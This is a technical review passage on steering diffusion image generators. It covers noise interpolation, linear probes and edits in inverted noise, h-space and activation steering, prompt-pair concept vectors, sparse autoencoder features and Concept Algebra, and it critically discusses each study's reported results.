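If the inputs are independent Gaussian draws, z has exactly the same distribution as the model's starting noise, not just the right length. The formula also covers weights that are negative or don't add up to 1, so it can map out whole planes of images. An extra term handles Gaussians with a nonzero mean. For two perpendicular noises, LOL and slerp trace the same arc at different speeds.

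Bodin and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using inverted photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. They mixed only photographs of the same class, so a classifier should still recognise that class in the mixed image, and they used this as one measure. The other was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower scores are better. Norm-aware optimisation searches numerically for a path along which the noise vectors have likely lengths.

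| Method | Pairs: class recognised | Pairs: FID | Groups of 3 to 25: class recognised | Groups: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.9% | 199 | 0.3% | 310 |
| Slerp | 64.6% | 42.6 | – | – |
| Rescaling to the likeliest length | – | – | 44.6% | 88.4 |
| Norm-aware optimisation | 62.1% | 46.0 | 44.0% | 93.0 |
| LOL | 67.4% | 38.9 | 46.3% | 87.7 |

Every repair is far better than plain averaging, with small differences among the repairs. The optimisation took about 30 seconds per path, while the formulas took milliseconds.

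But the right length is not enough to produce a good image. A vector whose 16,384 entries all equal 1 has a length of 128 but looks nothing like noise. Bodin and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 constant vectors of the most likely length, and generation failed in both.

### A plausible path can still change the subject

LOL and slerp ensure that each point on a path resembles a fresh sample of noise. But a fresh sample can produce any image in the model's range, so this resemblance gives no reason to expect that the midpoint between the noise inputs for two images of men will also produce a man. The generated image changes continuously with the noise, but it may pass through other concepts along the path.

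*Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Hahm, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows a spherical path between two male faces that passes through a woman's face. In another example, moving along an age direction abruptly changes the apparent gender. Faces on these paths can look realistic at every point, so FID would not reveal these unintended changes.

To reduce such detours, they added a term to the training loss that encourages the first half of the denoiser to preserve distances and angles, up to an overall scale, as it maps x_t to h-space. They measured the effect with perceptual path length, which is the visual difference between images generated from two noises a tiny step apart, divided by the square of the step. On CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits, path length fell from 648 to 455 for a model that works on pixels, while FID rose slightly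 from 15.89 to 16.18. For a model that works on compressed codes, path length fell only from 439 to 397.

A lower score means the images change less abruptly on average, but it doesn't show which concept changes. A separate measure of how well hyperplanes separate facial attributes also improved, from 1.91 to 1.51 in the pixel model (lower is better). These gains required further training, so they don't help someone steering an existing model as it is.

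### The Universal Normal Embedding

Interpolation needs two images, whereas steering needs one direction that has the same meaning for every image. Tasker, Betser and colleagues (2026), in *The Universal Normal Embedding*, argue that the noise contains such directions. They propose that image generators share a Gaussian space with image encoders, the networks that turn a picture into a vector for recognition or search. Each model's vectors are a linear view of that space with some model-specific noise:

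ẑ = Cz + ε.

Here z is a point in the shared space, C is the model's linear map, and ẑ is either an encoder's output or a generator's starting noise. Under the hypothesis, hyperplanes in the shared space also separate semantic properties, such as smiling from not smiling.

Their theoretical argument for straight directions is that if a property y and the noise vector z are jointly Gaussian, the expected value of y given z is a linear function, w·z + b. But z can be Gaussian without y and z being jointly Gaussian. If y depended on the square of one entry of z, for example, no linear function of z could predict it, so the case for linearity rests on the experiments.

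Tasker and colleagues took 19,867 images from CelebA, a set of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes such as smiling, bald and young. They used DDIM inversion with an empty prompt to recover a starting noise for each face in Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a latent consistency model, which is a related model designed to generate images in a few steps. They also ran the faces through five encoders, including versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, and DINOv3, which learns from images alone. They fitted linear probes on 15,893 faces and tested them on the other 3,974.

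The probes on inverted noise were only slightly less accurate than those on the encoders' vectors, and the same attributes tended to be easy or hard to predict in both. Tasker and colleagues then fitted linear maps from the noise to the encoder spaces. The mapped vectors had an average cosine of about 0.80 with the true vectors for one version of CLIP, 0.73 for a version of OpenCLIP and 0.55 for DINOv3. Probes trained on the encoders' vectors also worked on the mapped vectors, losing at most 0.23 percentage points of accuracy.

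They then used the probe weights w as steering vectors. Adding αw to the inverted noise and running the sampler forwards made faces look older, more smiling or more masculine, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. In true Gaussian noise, which varies equally in all directions, the probe weights for a linear attribute would be parallel to the difference between the class means, so the mismatch between these two directions that interfered with steering in some language models should disappear.

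Some edits changed more than intended. Adding a goatee also altered the shape of the face, for instance. To prevent this, Tasker and colleagues removed from the first attribute's direction w_1 its component along the direction of the unwanted one, w_2:

w̃_1 = w_1 − (w_1 · w_2 / ‖w_2‖²) w_2.

Suppose w_1 is (0.8, 0.6) and w_2 is (1, 0). The corrected direction is (0, 0.6), and moving along it leaves the second probe's score unchanged. But a step of strength 1 raises the first probe's score by only 0.36, compared with 1 along w_1, so the same rise takes a strength about 2.8 times as large. The second attribute can still change if it depends on the noise in ways the second probe doesn't capture.

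### How much the probes and edits establish

High accuracy on CelebA can be misleading because its labels are uneven. Only about 2% of its faces are bald, for example, and always guessing the more common label gives an average accuracy of roughly 80% over the 40 attributes. Tasker and colleagues do not report this baseline, but they do report the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which uneven labels do not inflate. Probes on the noise did substantially better on this measure than probes on raw pixels, so label frequencies alone do not explain their performance.

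The high cosine similarities also need a baseline. Encoder vectors for faces probably resemble one another, so a map that ignored the noise and always produced the average face vector might also score well. Only an improvement over that constant output would be evidence that the spaces are linked.

The choice of images also makes linear probing easier. CelebA faces are centred, so the mouth appears in nearly the same part of every 64 × 64 grid. A linear probe assigns one fixed weight to each position, so it can detect a smile from the values there. In ordinary photographs, a smiling face could be anywhere in the frame, and the same weights would miss it. Tasker and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the probes and edits on animal faces, but those images are also close-ups.

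Most of the evidence for the edits is visual. The examples show that straight edits can work on these faces, but not how often they do. In the quantitative test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, CLIP places the image closer to the name of the attribute as the edit gets stronger. The test does not include a success rate for individual faces or measure changes to the person's identity or other attributes.

### Sampled noise and inverted noise

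All of this evidence comes from inverted noise, so it might not apply to the freshly sampled noise that a generator normally starts from. Either kind of x_T determines the image, so whether the face will smile must be some function of the noise. For freshly sampled noise, that function may be highly nonlinear, whereas inverted noise may contain a faint trace of the picture that a linear probe can detect.

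The probing experiment suggests that such traces exist. Before fitting the probes, Tasker and colleagues reduced each noise vector to 500 principal components, the directions in which the vectors varied most. Fresh noise varies equally in every direction, so its 500 components would be arbitrary and would retain on average only 500/16,384, or about 3%, of the squared length of any concept's direction. Even if a single direction perfectly determined an evenly split attribute, a probe restricted to those components would be right only about 56% of the time. The actual probes were nearly as good as CLIP's, which is hard to explain unless inverted noise varies more along some directions than others and those directions carry the attributes.

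The noise schedule of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could produce this. As Landolsi and Kahl point out, the last noise level still contains about 0.07 of the clean image code. This remainder can matter because images vary far more in some directions than noise does. Suppose each entry of the clean code has a variance of 1 and a tenth of all the variation among aligned faces lies along one direction, such as from dark to light backgrounds. The clean codes then have a variance of 1,638 in that direction. Scaled by 0.07, they contribute 0.07² × 1,638, or about 8, to the variance of the noisy code in that direction, compared with about 1 from the noise. Principal component analysis would find that direction easily.

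In *There and Back Again*, Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja (2024) looked for traces directly. They generated images from known noise, inverted the images, and compared the recovered noise with the original. They averaged the 20 strongest correlations between entries within small patches. Fresh noise scores slightly above 0 on this measure by chance.

| Model | Fresh noise | Inverted noise |
|---|---|---|
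| DeepFloyd IF (pixels) | 0.039 | 0.498 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.036 | 0.155 |
| DiT, a diffusion transformer | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Latent diffusion model trained on CelebA | 0.039 | 0.045 |

The size of the effect varies widely, and the CelebA model hardly shows it, which suggests that not every face model leaves large traces. But the correlation measure covers only neighbouring entries and could miss a faint pattern spread over the whole face. The CelebA model's inverted noise did differ between regions. Its entries had a standard deviation of 0.45 in smooth areas of the image, such as plain backgrounds, and 0.59 elsewhere, compared with 1 in fresh noise.

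Staniszewski and colleagues traced the problem to the first 10% of inversion steps, when the image is still almost clean and most of the error builds up. In smooth areas, the substitute noise prediction that standard inversion uses varies too little.

The traces also affect steering. Slerp between the original noises gave images of steady quality along the whole path, while slerp between their inverted counterparts gave worse and less varied images near the middle. Both paths connected the same pictures, so the pictures cannot account for the difference. Changing the prompt also had less effect when generation started from inverted noise. In DeepFloyd IF, a measure of whether the image changed in the direction described by the new prompt fell from 0.776 with the original noise to 0.676 with inverted noise.

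As a remedy, Staniszewski and colleagues replace the first 4% of the inversion steps (two of 50) by adding random noise to the image, then run the remaining steps as usual. In DeepFloyd IF, this reduced the correlation from 0.64 to 0.05, the level of fresh noise in that test, without increasing the average reconstruction error of 0.07. In DiT, the correlation fell from 0.16 to 0.04, while the error rose from 0.05 to 0.07. Because the added noise is random, inverting the same image twice gives two different noises.

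Bodin and colleagues inverted 200 ImageNet photographs into noise vectors and used a standard statistical test to check whether each vector's entries followed the expected Gaussian distribution. Many vectors that reproduced their photographs well still failed the test badly, and interpolating between such vectors often gave poor images. Discarding the vectors that failed before interpolating avoided many of these poor results.

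Tasker and colleagues also ran normality tests, and inverted noise passed about as often as true Gaussian noise would. Bodin and colleagues got a different result because they examined the entries within each vector, whereas Tasker and colleagues projected the vectors onto random directions and examined the spread of the projections across images. A random projection adds up thousands of entries, and such sums tend to look Gaussian even when the entries don't. Points from a uniform distribution in just five dimensions passed one of these tests 76% of the time, so passing is weak evidence that inverted noise is free of traces.

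Averaging many inverted noises makes even a tiny trace conspicuous. Suppose that each one is a fresh noise e_n plus the same small pattern d. The average of N fresh noises has a length of about 128/√N, so restoring it to 128 multiplies everything by about √N:

rescaled average ≈ √N d + e′,

where e′ resembles fresh noise. For example, a channel mean of 0.03 would go unnoticed in one noise vector, since the mean of 4,096 fresh entries has a spread of 0.016. After 64 vectors are combined, the mean is 0.24, or 15 spreads from zero. LOL amplifies the pattern by the same factor, because its guarantee requires inputs that follow the Gaussian.

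Landolsi and Kahl observed this degeneration in images made from averages of up to 96 inverted noises. It remained when they used 500 inversion steps and when they inverted images the model had generated, with a little noise added. It also occurred in Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose last noise level contains none of the image, so the schedule cannot be the only cause. They reduced the degeneration by separating the mean of each channel, averaging those means without rescaling, and rescaling only the remainder.

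Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that slerp worked well for generated images and produced artefacts only with natural ones. But they judged example pictures, while Staniszewski and colleagues measured thousands of generated images and found a loss. For natural images, Zheng and colleagues clip extreme values in the inverted noise, add a little fresh noise and mix in some of the original pictures to replace lost detail.

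None of these studies repeats Tasker and colleagues' probes on fresh noise. One could generate faces from known draws of x_T, label the faces with a classifier, and train separate probes on the original draws and on the noise recovered by inverting the faces. If accuracy were high only on the recovered noise, the probes would be detecting traces left by the inversion.

Even then, the edits might work on fresh noise. During training, the denoiser's noisiest inputs still contain 7% of the image, so it can learn to treat a faint pattern as evidence of what the picture should show. Adding a faint smile to the noise could then produce a smiling face, even if fresh noise has no natural smile direction. Researchers could test this by adding the same vector to thousands of fresh draws and counting how often the expression changes. Until someone runs these tests, the study supports linear decoding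 and some successful edits in the inverted noise of aligned faces, but not a general claim about the starting noise.

### Learning a separate code

In 2021 Preechakul and colleagues took a different approach with diffusion autoencoders, which learn a second code for the image's meaning. An encoder compresses the image into 512 numbers, and the denoiser receives this semantic code along with x_t at every step. The two networks train together on the usual denoising task. At high noise levels, x_t contains little information about the image, so the encoder lowers the error most by supplying broad features such as pose, hair and expression.

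DDIM inversion with the semantic code held fixed then finds an x_T that captures the remaining detail. To edit a face, the user moves the semantic code along a linear classifier's direction and decodes it with the same x_T. Because the edit doesn't change x_T, the noise keeps its normal statistics. The semantic code conditions the denoiser, much as a text embedding does, and is not a generative latent because the sampler never updates it.

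This gives steering a smaller, learned space, but the semantic code has no preset distribution, so generating new faces requires a second diffusion model to produce plausible codes. The encoder and the denoiser also have to be trained together. *InfoDiffusion* (2023) kept the learned code and added a training term that rewards information shared between the code and the image. Others avoided the extra code. Hahm and colleagues noted that the approach relies on additional conditioning information, and they reshaped the noise space itself. Kwon and colleagues objected that the approach cannot use a pretrained diffusion model, and they looked for directions in a pretrained model's own activations.

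## Adding directions to activations inside an image generator

In 2022, Kwon, Jeong and Uh looked for directions in h-space, the bottleneck activations of a pretrained U-Net. A vector added there affects the image only through the noise prediction, so their method needs a rule for the sampler as well as the vector.

### The asymmetric update

A DDIM step uses the noise prediction twice, once to estimate the clean image and once to supply the smaller amount of noise that the sampler adds back. Kwon and colleagues use the edited prediction only for the estimate. If ε is the ordinary prediction and ε′ is the prediction with Δh added to the bottleneck, the next state is

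x_s = α_s (x_t − β_t ε′)/α_t + β_s ε.

The asymmetric update moves x_s by −α_s σ_t δ, where σ is the ratio β/α at a given noise level and δ is ε′ − ε. With ε′ in both places, x_s would move by only −α_s (σ_t − σ_s) δ, because the noise added back would cancel part of the change. If σ falls by 10% in a step, this smaller shift is a tenth of the asymmetric one.

Both versions move x_s along the same δ, so a larger Δh should make up for the difference. This fits Haas and colleagues' results in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*. Asymmetry amplified their edits, but ordinary sampling with a rescaled vector gave very similar pictures and ran the denoiser once per step instead of twice.

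Kwon and colleagues train a small network to predict Δh from the current bottleneck activation, and use CLIP to check whether the image changes as a pair of text descriptions specifies. According to *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the edit runs over the early, high-noise steps, which determine the image's broad content. The sampler then continues without the edit, and adds fresh noise in the last steps to improve image quality.

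Kwon and colleagues claimed that the same Δh has the same effect on different images, that scaling it scales the edit, that adding two Δh vectors makes both edits, and that one vector works at every sampling step. The first claim is the most important for steering, and it is not obvious, because the small network computes a new Δh for every image.

### How well the claims held up

Haas and colleagues tested h-space in a model trained on CelebA faces, where the bottleneck holds 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. They swapped the bottleneck activations of two generated faces at every step while keeping each face's starting noise. This exchanged gender and other high-level features but not the backgrounds, since h-space does not contain everything about the picture.

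One method found a direction for a labelled attribute by generating faces, scoring them with a classifier, and subtracting the average activation of the lowest-scoring faces from that of the highest-scoring. The direction has a separate vector for each sampling step. Adding these directions to the activations for new faces changed smiles, glasses, age, gender and pose, and several could be combined in one picture.

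They also computed a smile direction in the starting noise from the same kind of examples, but it took more than 200 of them to match what h-space achieved with a few. These faces came from freshly sampled noise, so the comparison is some evidence that fresh noise can have a usable smile direction, which the studies of inverted noise left open. However, this evidence rests on a small set of example pictures.

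The directions were badly entangled, so an edit meant to change one attribute also changed others. Haas and colleagues edited 100 random faces with each of five directions, repeated this ten times, and measured the change in CLIP's score for each attribute. They then used projection to remove the overlaps between directions, as Tasker and colleagues later did for directions in the noise.

| Direction | Change in intended attribute, before and after projection | Change in gender, before and after | Largest unintended change after projection |
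|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26, 0.24 | 0.31, 0.09 | Glasses, 0.20 |
| Glasses | 0.32, 0.38 | 0.66, 0.07 | Hat, 0.36 |
| Age | 0.74, 0.59 | 0.66, 0.16 | Glasses, 0.38 |
| Gender | 0.66, 0.39 | – | Smile, 0.20 |
| Hat | 0.41, 0.44 | 0.66, 0.02 | Smile, 0.13 |

Before projection, adding glasses or a hat changed the apparent gender as much as the gender direction did. Projection removed most of this effect. But it hardly reduced the effect of the age direction on glasses, which was 0.40 before, and the effect of the glasses direction on hats rose from 0.14 to 0.36. Making vectors perpendicular evidently doesn't guarantee that their effects are independent. CLIP may also contribute to these figures if it associates older faces with glasses.

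Haas and colleagues examined the main directions in which the activations varied and, without using any labels, found ones for pose, gender, age and smiling. Random vectors of the same length barely changed the picture, and longer ones ruined it. In models trained on churches and bedrooms, directions found this way were much harder to interpret. Haas and colleagues attribute the success on faces to the alignment of the training pictures, which also made linear probing of the noise easier.

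Averages over many faces mostly missed local changes, such as closing the eyes. To find local changes, Haas and colleagues looked for the changes in h that most alter the noise prediction for one particular image. These are the leading right singular vectors of the Jacobian of the prediction with respect to h. Adding them to h opened and closed eyes and mouths or raised eyebrows, and vectors found from one face had similar effects on others.

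Directions in the sampler's state, x_t, seem to depend more on the image. In 2023, Park, Kwon, Jo and Uh looked for changes in one image's x_t that produce large changes in h-space. Zhang and colleagues report that, for many attributes, averaging these changes over images does not give a general direction, and that strong edits require recomputing the direction along the way.

Zhang and colleagues instead learned directions in h-space, using models of handwritten digits, anime faces, celebrity faces and dogs. One network proposed a shift, and a second predicted the direction and size of that shift from the original and shifted pictures. A third rejected unrealistic pictures. The training therefore rewarded directions with distinguishable effects.

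On celebrity faces, the second network identified the right direction out of 256 for 93% of the pairs. Human assessors accepted a direction only if it changed all eight test examples smoothly, consistently and interpretably. Their average marks out of 1 were 0.28 for celebrity faces, 0.31 for dogs, 0.36 for anime faces and 0.52 for digits. Low marks were partly inevitable because the researchers deliberately asked for more directions than they expected to find. Even so, a direction that a network can recognise may not match a concept that a person would want to steer.

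Their shift, like Kwon and colleagues', depended on the image, so they tested whether this was necessary. They averaged the shifts over 20 images, and then over the sampling steps as well. The edits looked almost the same with the original shifts and with both averages. This is the most direct check of the first and fourth claims, but they show it for only two example edits.

### After the bottleneck

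h-space belongs to an earlier generation of image generators. Diffusion transformers have no bottleneck, so nothing in the architecture marks one layer as the natural place to steer. The basic procedure still works, but the choice of blocks becomes an experimental question.

Butt and colleagues chose block 18 of FLUX.1's 57, the last block that processes text and image in separate streams. They compared activation norms and patched activations, and found that this block had the most influence on the attributes they studied. They extracted their vectors from what the block adds to the residual stream, then applied them there and at every later block, rescaled to the typical size of each block's activations.

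Steering a U-Net sometimes works better outside the bottleneck. Wang and colleagues steered a small model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, towards a chosen class. Steering worked 97.9% of the time at the last encoder block before the bottleneck, 95.4% at a decoder block, and 47.4% at the bottleneck. They suggest the bottleneck did worse because its 4 × 4 grid holds little spatial detail and because the skip connections bring unedited encoder features back in after it.

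Their other experiments favour the first cause. They steered faces successfully at the bottleneck of a model where that layer has an 8 × 8 grid, the same size as in the encoder and decoder blocks that worked on CIFAR-10. They did not compare blocks on faces, so another block might have worked better.

### One network at many noise levels

A vector that separates dogs from cats in a diffusion model's activations near the end of generation may not do so near the start, a difficulty that language models do not pose. The diffusion model runs the same denoiser dozens of times for one picture, on inputs that range from pure noise to a nearly finished image.

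Wang and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 with two sets of linear probes, each trained on 10,000 activations and tested on a held-out fifth. For the first set, they added noise to labelled photographs, recorded the denoiser's activations, and trained the probes to identify each photograph's class from them. Accuracy was close to chance at high noise levels and exceeded 80% at low levels.

For the second set, they recorded activations while the model generated pictures, and labelled each activation with the class of the finished picture. These probes worked even at high noise levels. Both results make sense, because noise added to a photograph is unrelated to the subject and hides it, while the initial noise in deterministic sampling determines the subject. An early sampling state can therefore contain information about the finished picture.

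The second kind of activation seems well suited to early steering vectors, but collecting it requires generating and labelling many pictures of the target, which takes a lot of work if the model rarely produces the target. Noised photographs need only one run of the denoiser each, so Wang and colleagues compared the directions they yield at different noise levels. Directions from low noise levels aligned well with those from intermediate levels and poorly with those from high levels.

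They explain the pattern with a simplified model, in which two classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance Σ and means that differ by d. At noise-to-signal ratio σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to

(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹ d.

Suppose the variances along two axes are 4 and 0.25, and the class means differ by (2, 1). For clean data, the classifier's direction is 83° from the first axis. As the noise level σ rises to 0.5, 2 and 10, the angle falls to 77°, 43° and 27°, the last almost parallel to the difference in means. The best possible accuracy falls from 87% on clean data to 54% at σ = 10. A vector learned at low noise therefore stays close to correct at first but becomes increasingly wrong as noise increases, and by then the noisy examples contain too little information to learn a replacement. Real activations need not follow this model, but the measured similarities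 have the same overall pattern.

### Steering in two stages

Noise-Aligned RFM Steering, the method that Wang and colleagues built on these findings, treats high noise levels separately. It uses labelled examples of the target, such as a new animal species, to steer a model trained without labels.

At high noise levels it adds no vector to the activations. It fits two simple denoisers to the images themselves, one to the target class and one to the whole dataset. Each knows only the average picture μ, the main directions v_j in which pictures vary, and the variance ν_j along each. Writing x̃ for x_t/α_t, the class denoiser estimates the clean image as

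D_c(x̃) = μ_c + Σ_j [ν_j/(ν_j + σ²)] (v_j · (x̃ − μ_c)) v_j.

The sampler adds a multiple of D_c − D_all to its estimate, where D_c is the denoiser for the class and D_all is the denoiser for the whole dataset. When σ is very large, the fractions approach zero, so the correction approaches the class's average picture minus the overall average. This can set the rough colours and layout, which are about all that can be set at high noise.

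At intermediate and low noise levels, the method uses a direction v found by a Recursive Feature Machine, the algorithm that produced the 512 concept vectors in language models. For CIFAR-10, the training activations all come from a single low noise level, with σ about 0.21. During sampling, the chosen block's activation h becomes

h′ = h + w‖h‖v,

where v has length 1. The sampler also runs the denoiser without the edit and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates:

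x̂_0 = x̂_0,base + s(x̂_0,steered − x̂_0,base).

Both factors can be large. On CIFAR-10, w is 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation, and s is 2.

The main baseline, TFG, computes a classifier's gradients during sampling to push the picture towards the target. TFG needs no training on noisy images, while a second baseline, classifier guidance, uses a classifier trained on them. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results.

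| Method | Pictures of the target class | FID | Time for 16 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFG | 77.1% | 73.9 | 101.7 s |
| Classifier guidance | 86.0% | 41.9 | 6.9 s |
| High-noise correction only | 80% | 120 | 5.8 s |
| Activation steering only | 94.8% | 40.3 | 6.8 s |
| Both stages | 96.6% | 41.4 | 6.2 s |

The activation vector accounts for nearly all of the success, and the high-noise correction adds only 1.8 percentage points. The full method is more accurate than TFG, runs about 16 times as fast and produces better images. It is also more accurate than classifier guidance, with nearly the same speed and image quality. Two other classifiers gave similar accuracy. By one measure, the generated images also cover slightly more of the real images' variety than those from either baseline.

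One direction worked over a wide range of noise levels, as the similarity measurements suggested. Steering with the vector alone gave 90.2% accuracy when applied only in the second half of the 100 steps, 24.2% in the first half, and 13.4% in a narrow band around the noise level of the training examples. The vector therefore seems to work by being applied over many steps. At the halfway point, the noise on this schedule is still about three times as strong as the signal, and steering from there could usually override whatever class the early noise had favoured.

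The results were weaker on harder tasks. The face results use log-KID, an image-quality score that, like FID, is better when lower.

| Task | TFG: success | TFG: quality score | Two-stage method: success | Two-stage method: quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ImageNet classes | 59.8% | FID 165 | 75.8% | FID 98 |
| Gender and age of faces | 75.2% | log-KID −3.9 | 96.0% | log-KID −2.0 |
| Gender and hair of faces | 76.0% | log-KID −3.6 | 83.3% | log-KID −2.4 |
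| Four bird species | 2.2% | FID 259 | 14.1% | FID 72 |

On faces, the extra control came with lower image quality. Success also varied by target, from 97.7% for tandem bicycles in ImageNet to 30.5% for the kuvasz, a large white dog, where most of the errors were similar breeds. When a mean difference replaced the RFM direction, only 6.2% of the pictures showed a kuvasz, and the dogs mostly stood in the same pose. A test on one breed is not enough to show which method is better for images in general, and in language models the best way to compute a vector varied with the task.

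Entanglement appeared again when attributes were combined. In the face dataset, 97% of blond people are women, so a direction for blond hair also encodes gender. Adding a "male" direction to it produced blond men 68.4% of the time, compared with 46.7% for TFG. Blond men make up only 1% of the training images, so the vectors can produce combinations that were rare in training, but less reliably than common ones.

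Two further tests used models other than unlabelled U-Nets. In a diffusion transformer, SiT-XL/2, adding activation vectors to the high-noise correction raised accuracy on the four ImageNet classes from 12.9% to 61.3%, but the FID of 151.8 was still well above the U-Net's. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Wang and colleagues steered depth of field, which captions seldom mention. A vector computed from about 600 photographs of each kind reduced background sharpness by 27.6% on average over 100 pictures, and the main subject often remained recognisable.

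Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs examples of the target and that they have not yet tested it on more refined conditions, more complex datasets or more architectures. On ImageNet, the strengths and noise ranges differed for each class, as did the choice of blocks in the transformer. Someone with a new target would probably have to search for these settings, and the comparison of sampling times doesn't include the time spent searching.

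### Vectors from pairs of prompts

Examples are easier to get from a text-to-image model, because the concept can be written into the prompt. *CASteer* (2025) uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include a concept such as "anime style". It acts on the cross-attention layers, where each image patch takes in information from the text. For each layer and sampling step, it averages the layer's output over all the patches, then subtracts the average for the prompt without the concept from the average for the prompt with it to get a vector. To keep the concept out of a new picture, it subtracts a multiple of the matching vector at every layer and step.

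Using a separate vector for each layer and sampling step avoids reusing one vector across noise levels, but it requires storing many vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16 cross-attention layers, so 50 sampling steps require 800. These vectors can come from the model's own sampling runs because the model can already generate the concept on request, which it could not do for a new bird species. Averaging over patches also discards the concept's position. The vector can therefore be used with any composition, but it suits a style, which covers the whole picture, better than an object in one corner.

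Subtracting one concept can damage others. *RASteer* (2026) points out that CASteer's update also affects concepts the user wants to keep if their activations align positively with the erased direction. RASteer therefore also extracts directions for the concepts to keep, and splits the erased direction into a part along them and a part perpendicular to them. Haas and colleagues used the same projection on faces, where it removed many but not all side effects. RASteer also adjusts the steering strength according to how much the erased and kept directions overlap.

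FLUX-type transformers have no separate cross-attention layers because text and image vectors attend to each other jointly. *SHIFT* (2026) steers these models by changing the text stream, which is the prompt's hidden activations as they pass through the blocks alongside the image. It keeps a separate vector for each text token instead of averaging them into one direction, and scales the change by how relevant the concept is to the prompt. The method is meant to control several concepts independently.

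Steering can also happen before the denoiser, in the text embedding. The simplest version encodes two prompts, such as "a young person" and "an old person", and adds a multiple of the difference between their embeddings to the embedding of a new prompt. The embedding stays the same throughout sampling, so one vector works at every noise level. Because the embedding has a vector for each token, the user can change only the one for "woman" in a prompt about a woman and a man. Baumann and colleagues reported in 2024 that directions in CLIP's token embeddings allow gradual control over the attributes of a particular subject.

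A direction added to the text embedding can change an attribute only if the text encoder represents that attribute and the denoiser has learned to follow it. For depth of field, a vector computed from photographs may be more useful. Changing the vector for "woman" can also affect a man in the same picture, because attention spreads each token's influence over the picture.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

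All these methods start from a concept that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns directions first, and these are named afterwards. In an image generator, it can decompose the activation at every patch, which shows where each feature is active. A user can then add a feature's direction to only some patches, which a vector averaged over patches does not allow by itself.

In 2024, Surkov and colleagues trained autoencoders on the updates that several transformer blocks make inside SDXL Turbo, a U-Net model that can generate a picture in a single step. They found features that they could interpret and use to change the picture. One block mainly affected composition, another added local detail, and a third controlled colour, lighting and style.

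A one-step model largely avoids the problem of changing noise levels, so these results are easier to obtain there than in a 50-step model. Features are also hard to name accurately, because a feature that is active on dogs may promote fur when added elsewhere. In AxBench's tests on language models, autoencoder features steered worse than simple mean differences. Comparing the two in an image generator would be sensible before relying on a feature for a concept that prompts can already express.

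### Does a fixed vector limit control?

Wu and Summa (2026), in *SteeringDiffusion*, trained a small module for artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 0.34% as many parameters as the U-Net in one configuration. It turns the prompt into a short code v, from which it computes a scaling and a shift for the activations h at each chosen block:

Δ = s f(t) (γ(v) ⊙ h̃ + β(v)).

Here h̃ is the normalised activation, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, γ and β are learned functions, and s is the strength. f(t) keeps the change small at high noise levels and increases it towards the end, when texture and appearance are easiest to change. This schedule suits changes of style, but a change of object may need to start earlier, as it did when Wang and colleagues steered between classes.

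To test what a fixed direction could achieve, Wu and Summa extracted one from the module's changes. At the same similarity to the original picture, it produced about 69% of the module's style shift. Much of the effect therefore lies along one direction, but using it to reach stronger styles severely disrupted sampling.

The module can rescale individual channels, adapt to the prompt and vary its effect over the sampling steps, and it was trained for the task. These differences could explain the remaining 31%, so the gap does not show that the style follows a curve. Adding the module's abilities to the fixed vector one at a time would show which of them account for the gap.

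### Concept Algebra

Concept Algebra (Wang, Gui, Negrea and Veitch, 2023) uses linear structure differently. It edits the denoiser's output, where the concept corresponds to a subspace with several directions. This output is the predicted score, which points towards more probable images. The score equals the predicted noise multiplied by −1/β_t, so changing one is equivalent to changing the other.

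Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Understanding the Limitations of Diffusion Concept Algebra Through Food*, describe the procedure using style as an example. The user writes prompts that vary the style but keep the content the same, and computes the score for each one. The leading directions in which these scores vary span the style subspace. If P projects onto this subspace, the edited score is

s_edit = (I − P)s_orig + P s_new.

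The original prompt might be "a mall in photorealistic style", and the new prompt would name a painted style along with the content used to find the subspace. The edited score takes its component in the style subspace from the new prompt and the rest from the original. For example, if P keeps only the first of three coordinates, s_orig is (3, 1, 2) and s_new is (−1, 4, 5), then the edited score is (−1, 1, 2).

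The change P(s_new − s_orig) depends on the current noisy image, because both scores do. Concept Algebra can therefore work even if no fixed vector turns photographs into paintings. But it requires style and content to be causally separable, as does Park, Choe and Veitch's framework for language models. If the effect of a style depends on the content, no single subspace can contain all of the style without some of the content.

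Researchers had tried such methods mainly on faces and artistic styles, so Zeng and colleagues chose food, with regional cuisine as the style and the ingredient as the content. They projected the scores for many prompts onto the cuisine subspace and checked whether scores for the same region formed a cluster. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares distances within clusters to distances between them. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter, more distinct clusters.

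They then standardised the projections for each ingredient to remove any shift the ingredient caused across all regions. If the score rises a lot after this step, the supposed cuisine subspace also contains information about ingredients.

| Prompts | Silhouette score | After standardising |
|---|---|---|
| "[ingredient] in [region] cuisine" | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| "food in [region] cuisine made with [ingredient]" | 0.61 | 0.63 |
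| Regional foods, such as sushi, pasta and tacos | −0.17 | 0.54 |
| Cooking techniques, tested on raw chicken | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The first two rows use the same concepts, so the wording alone greatly changed how separable they were. Separation failed most clearly for regional foods. Bread can be part of a Japanese meal, so the two concepts are separable in meaning, but the model has learned strong associations between dishes and regions. Judging by the meaning of the words is therefore not enough to show that the model separates the concepts.

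The cooking techniques failed for another reason. Their clusters overlapped from the start, and the pictures hardly varied between techniques, which suggests that the subspace captured little about cooking. Standardising made no difference, so the content was probably not interfering.

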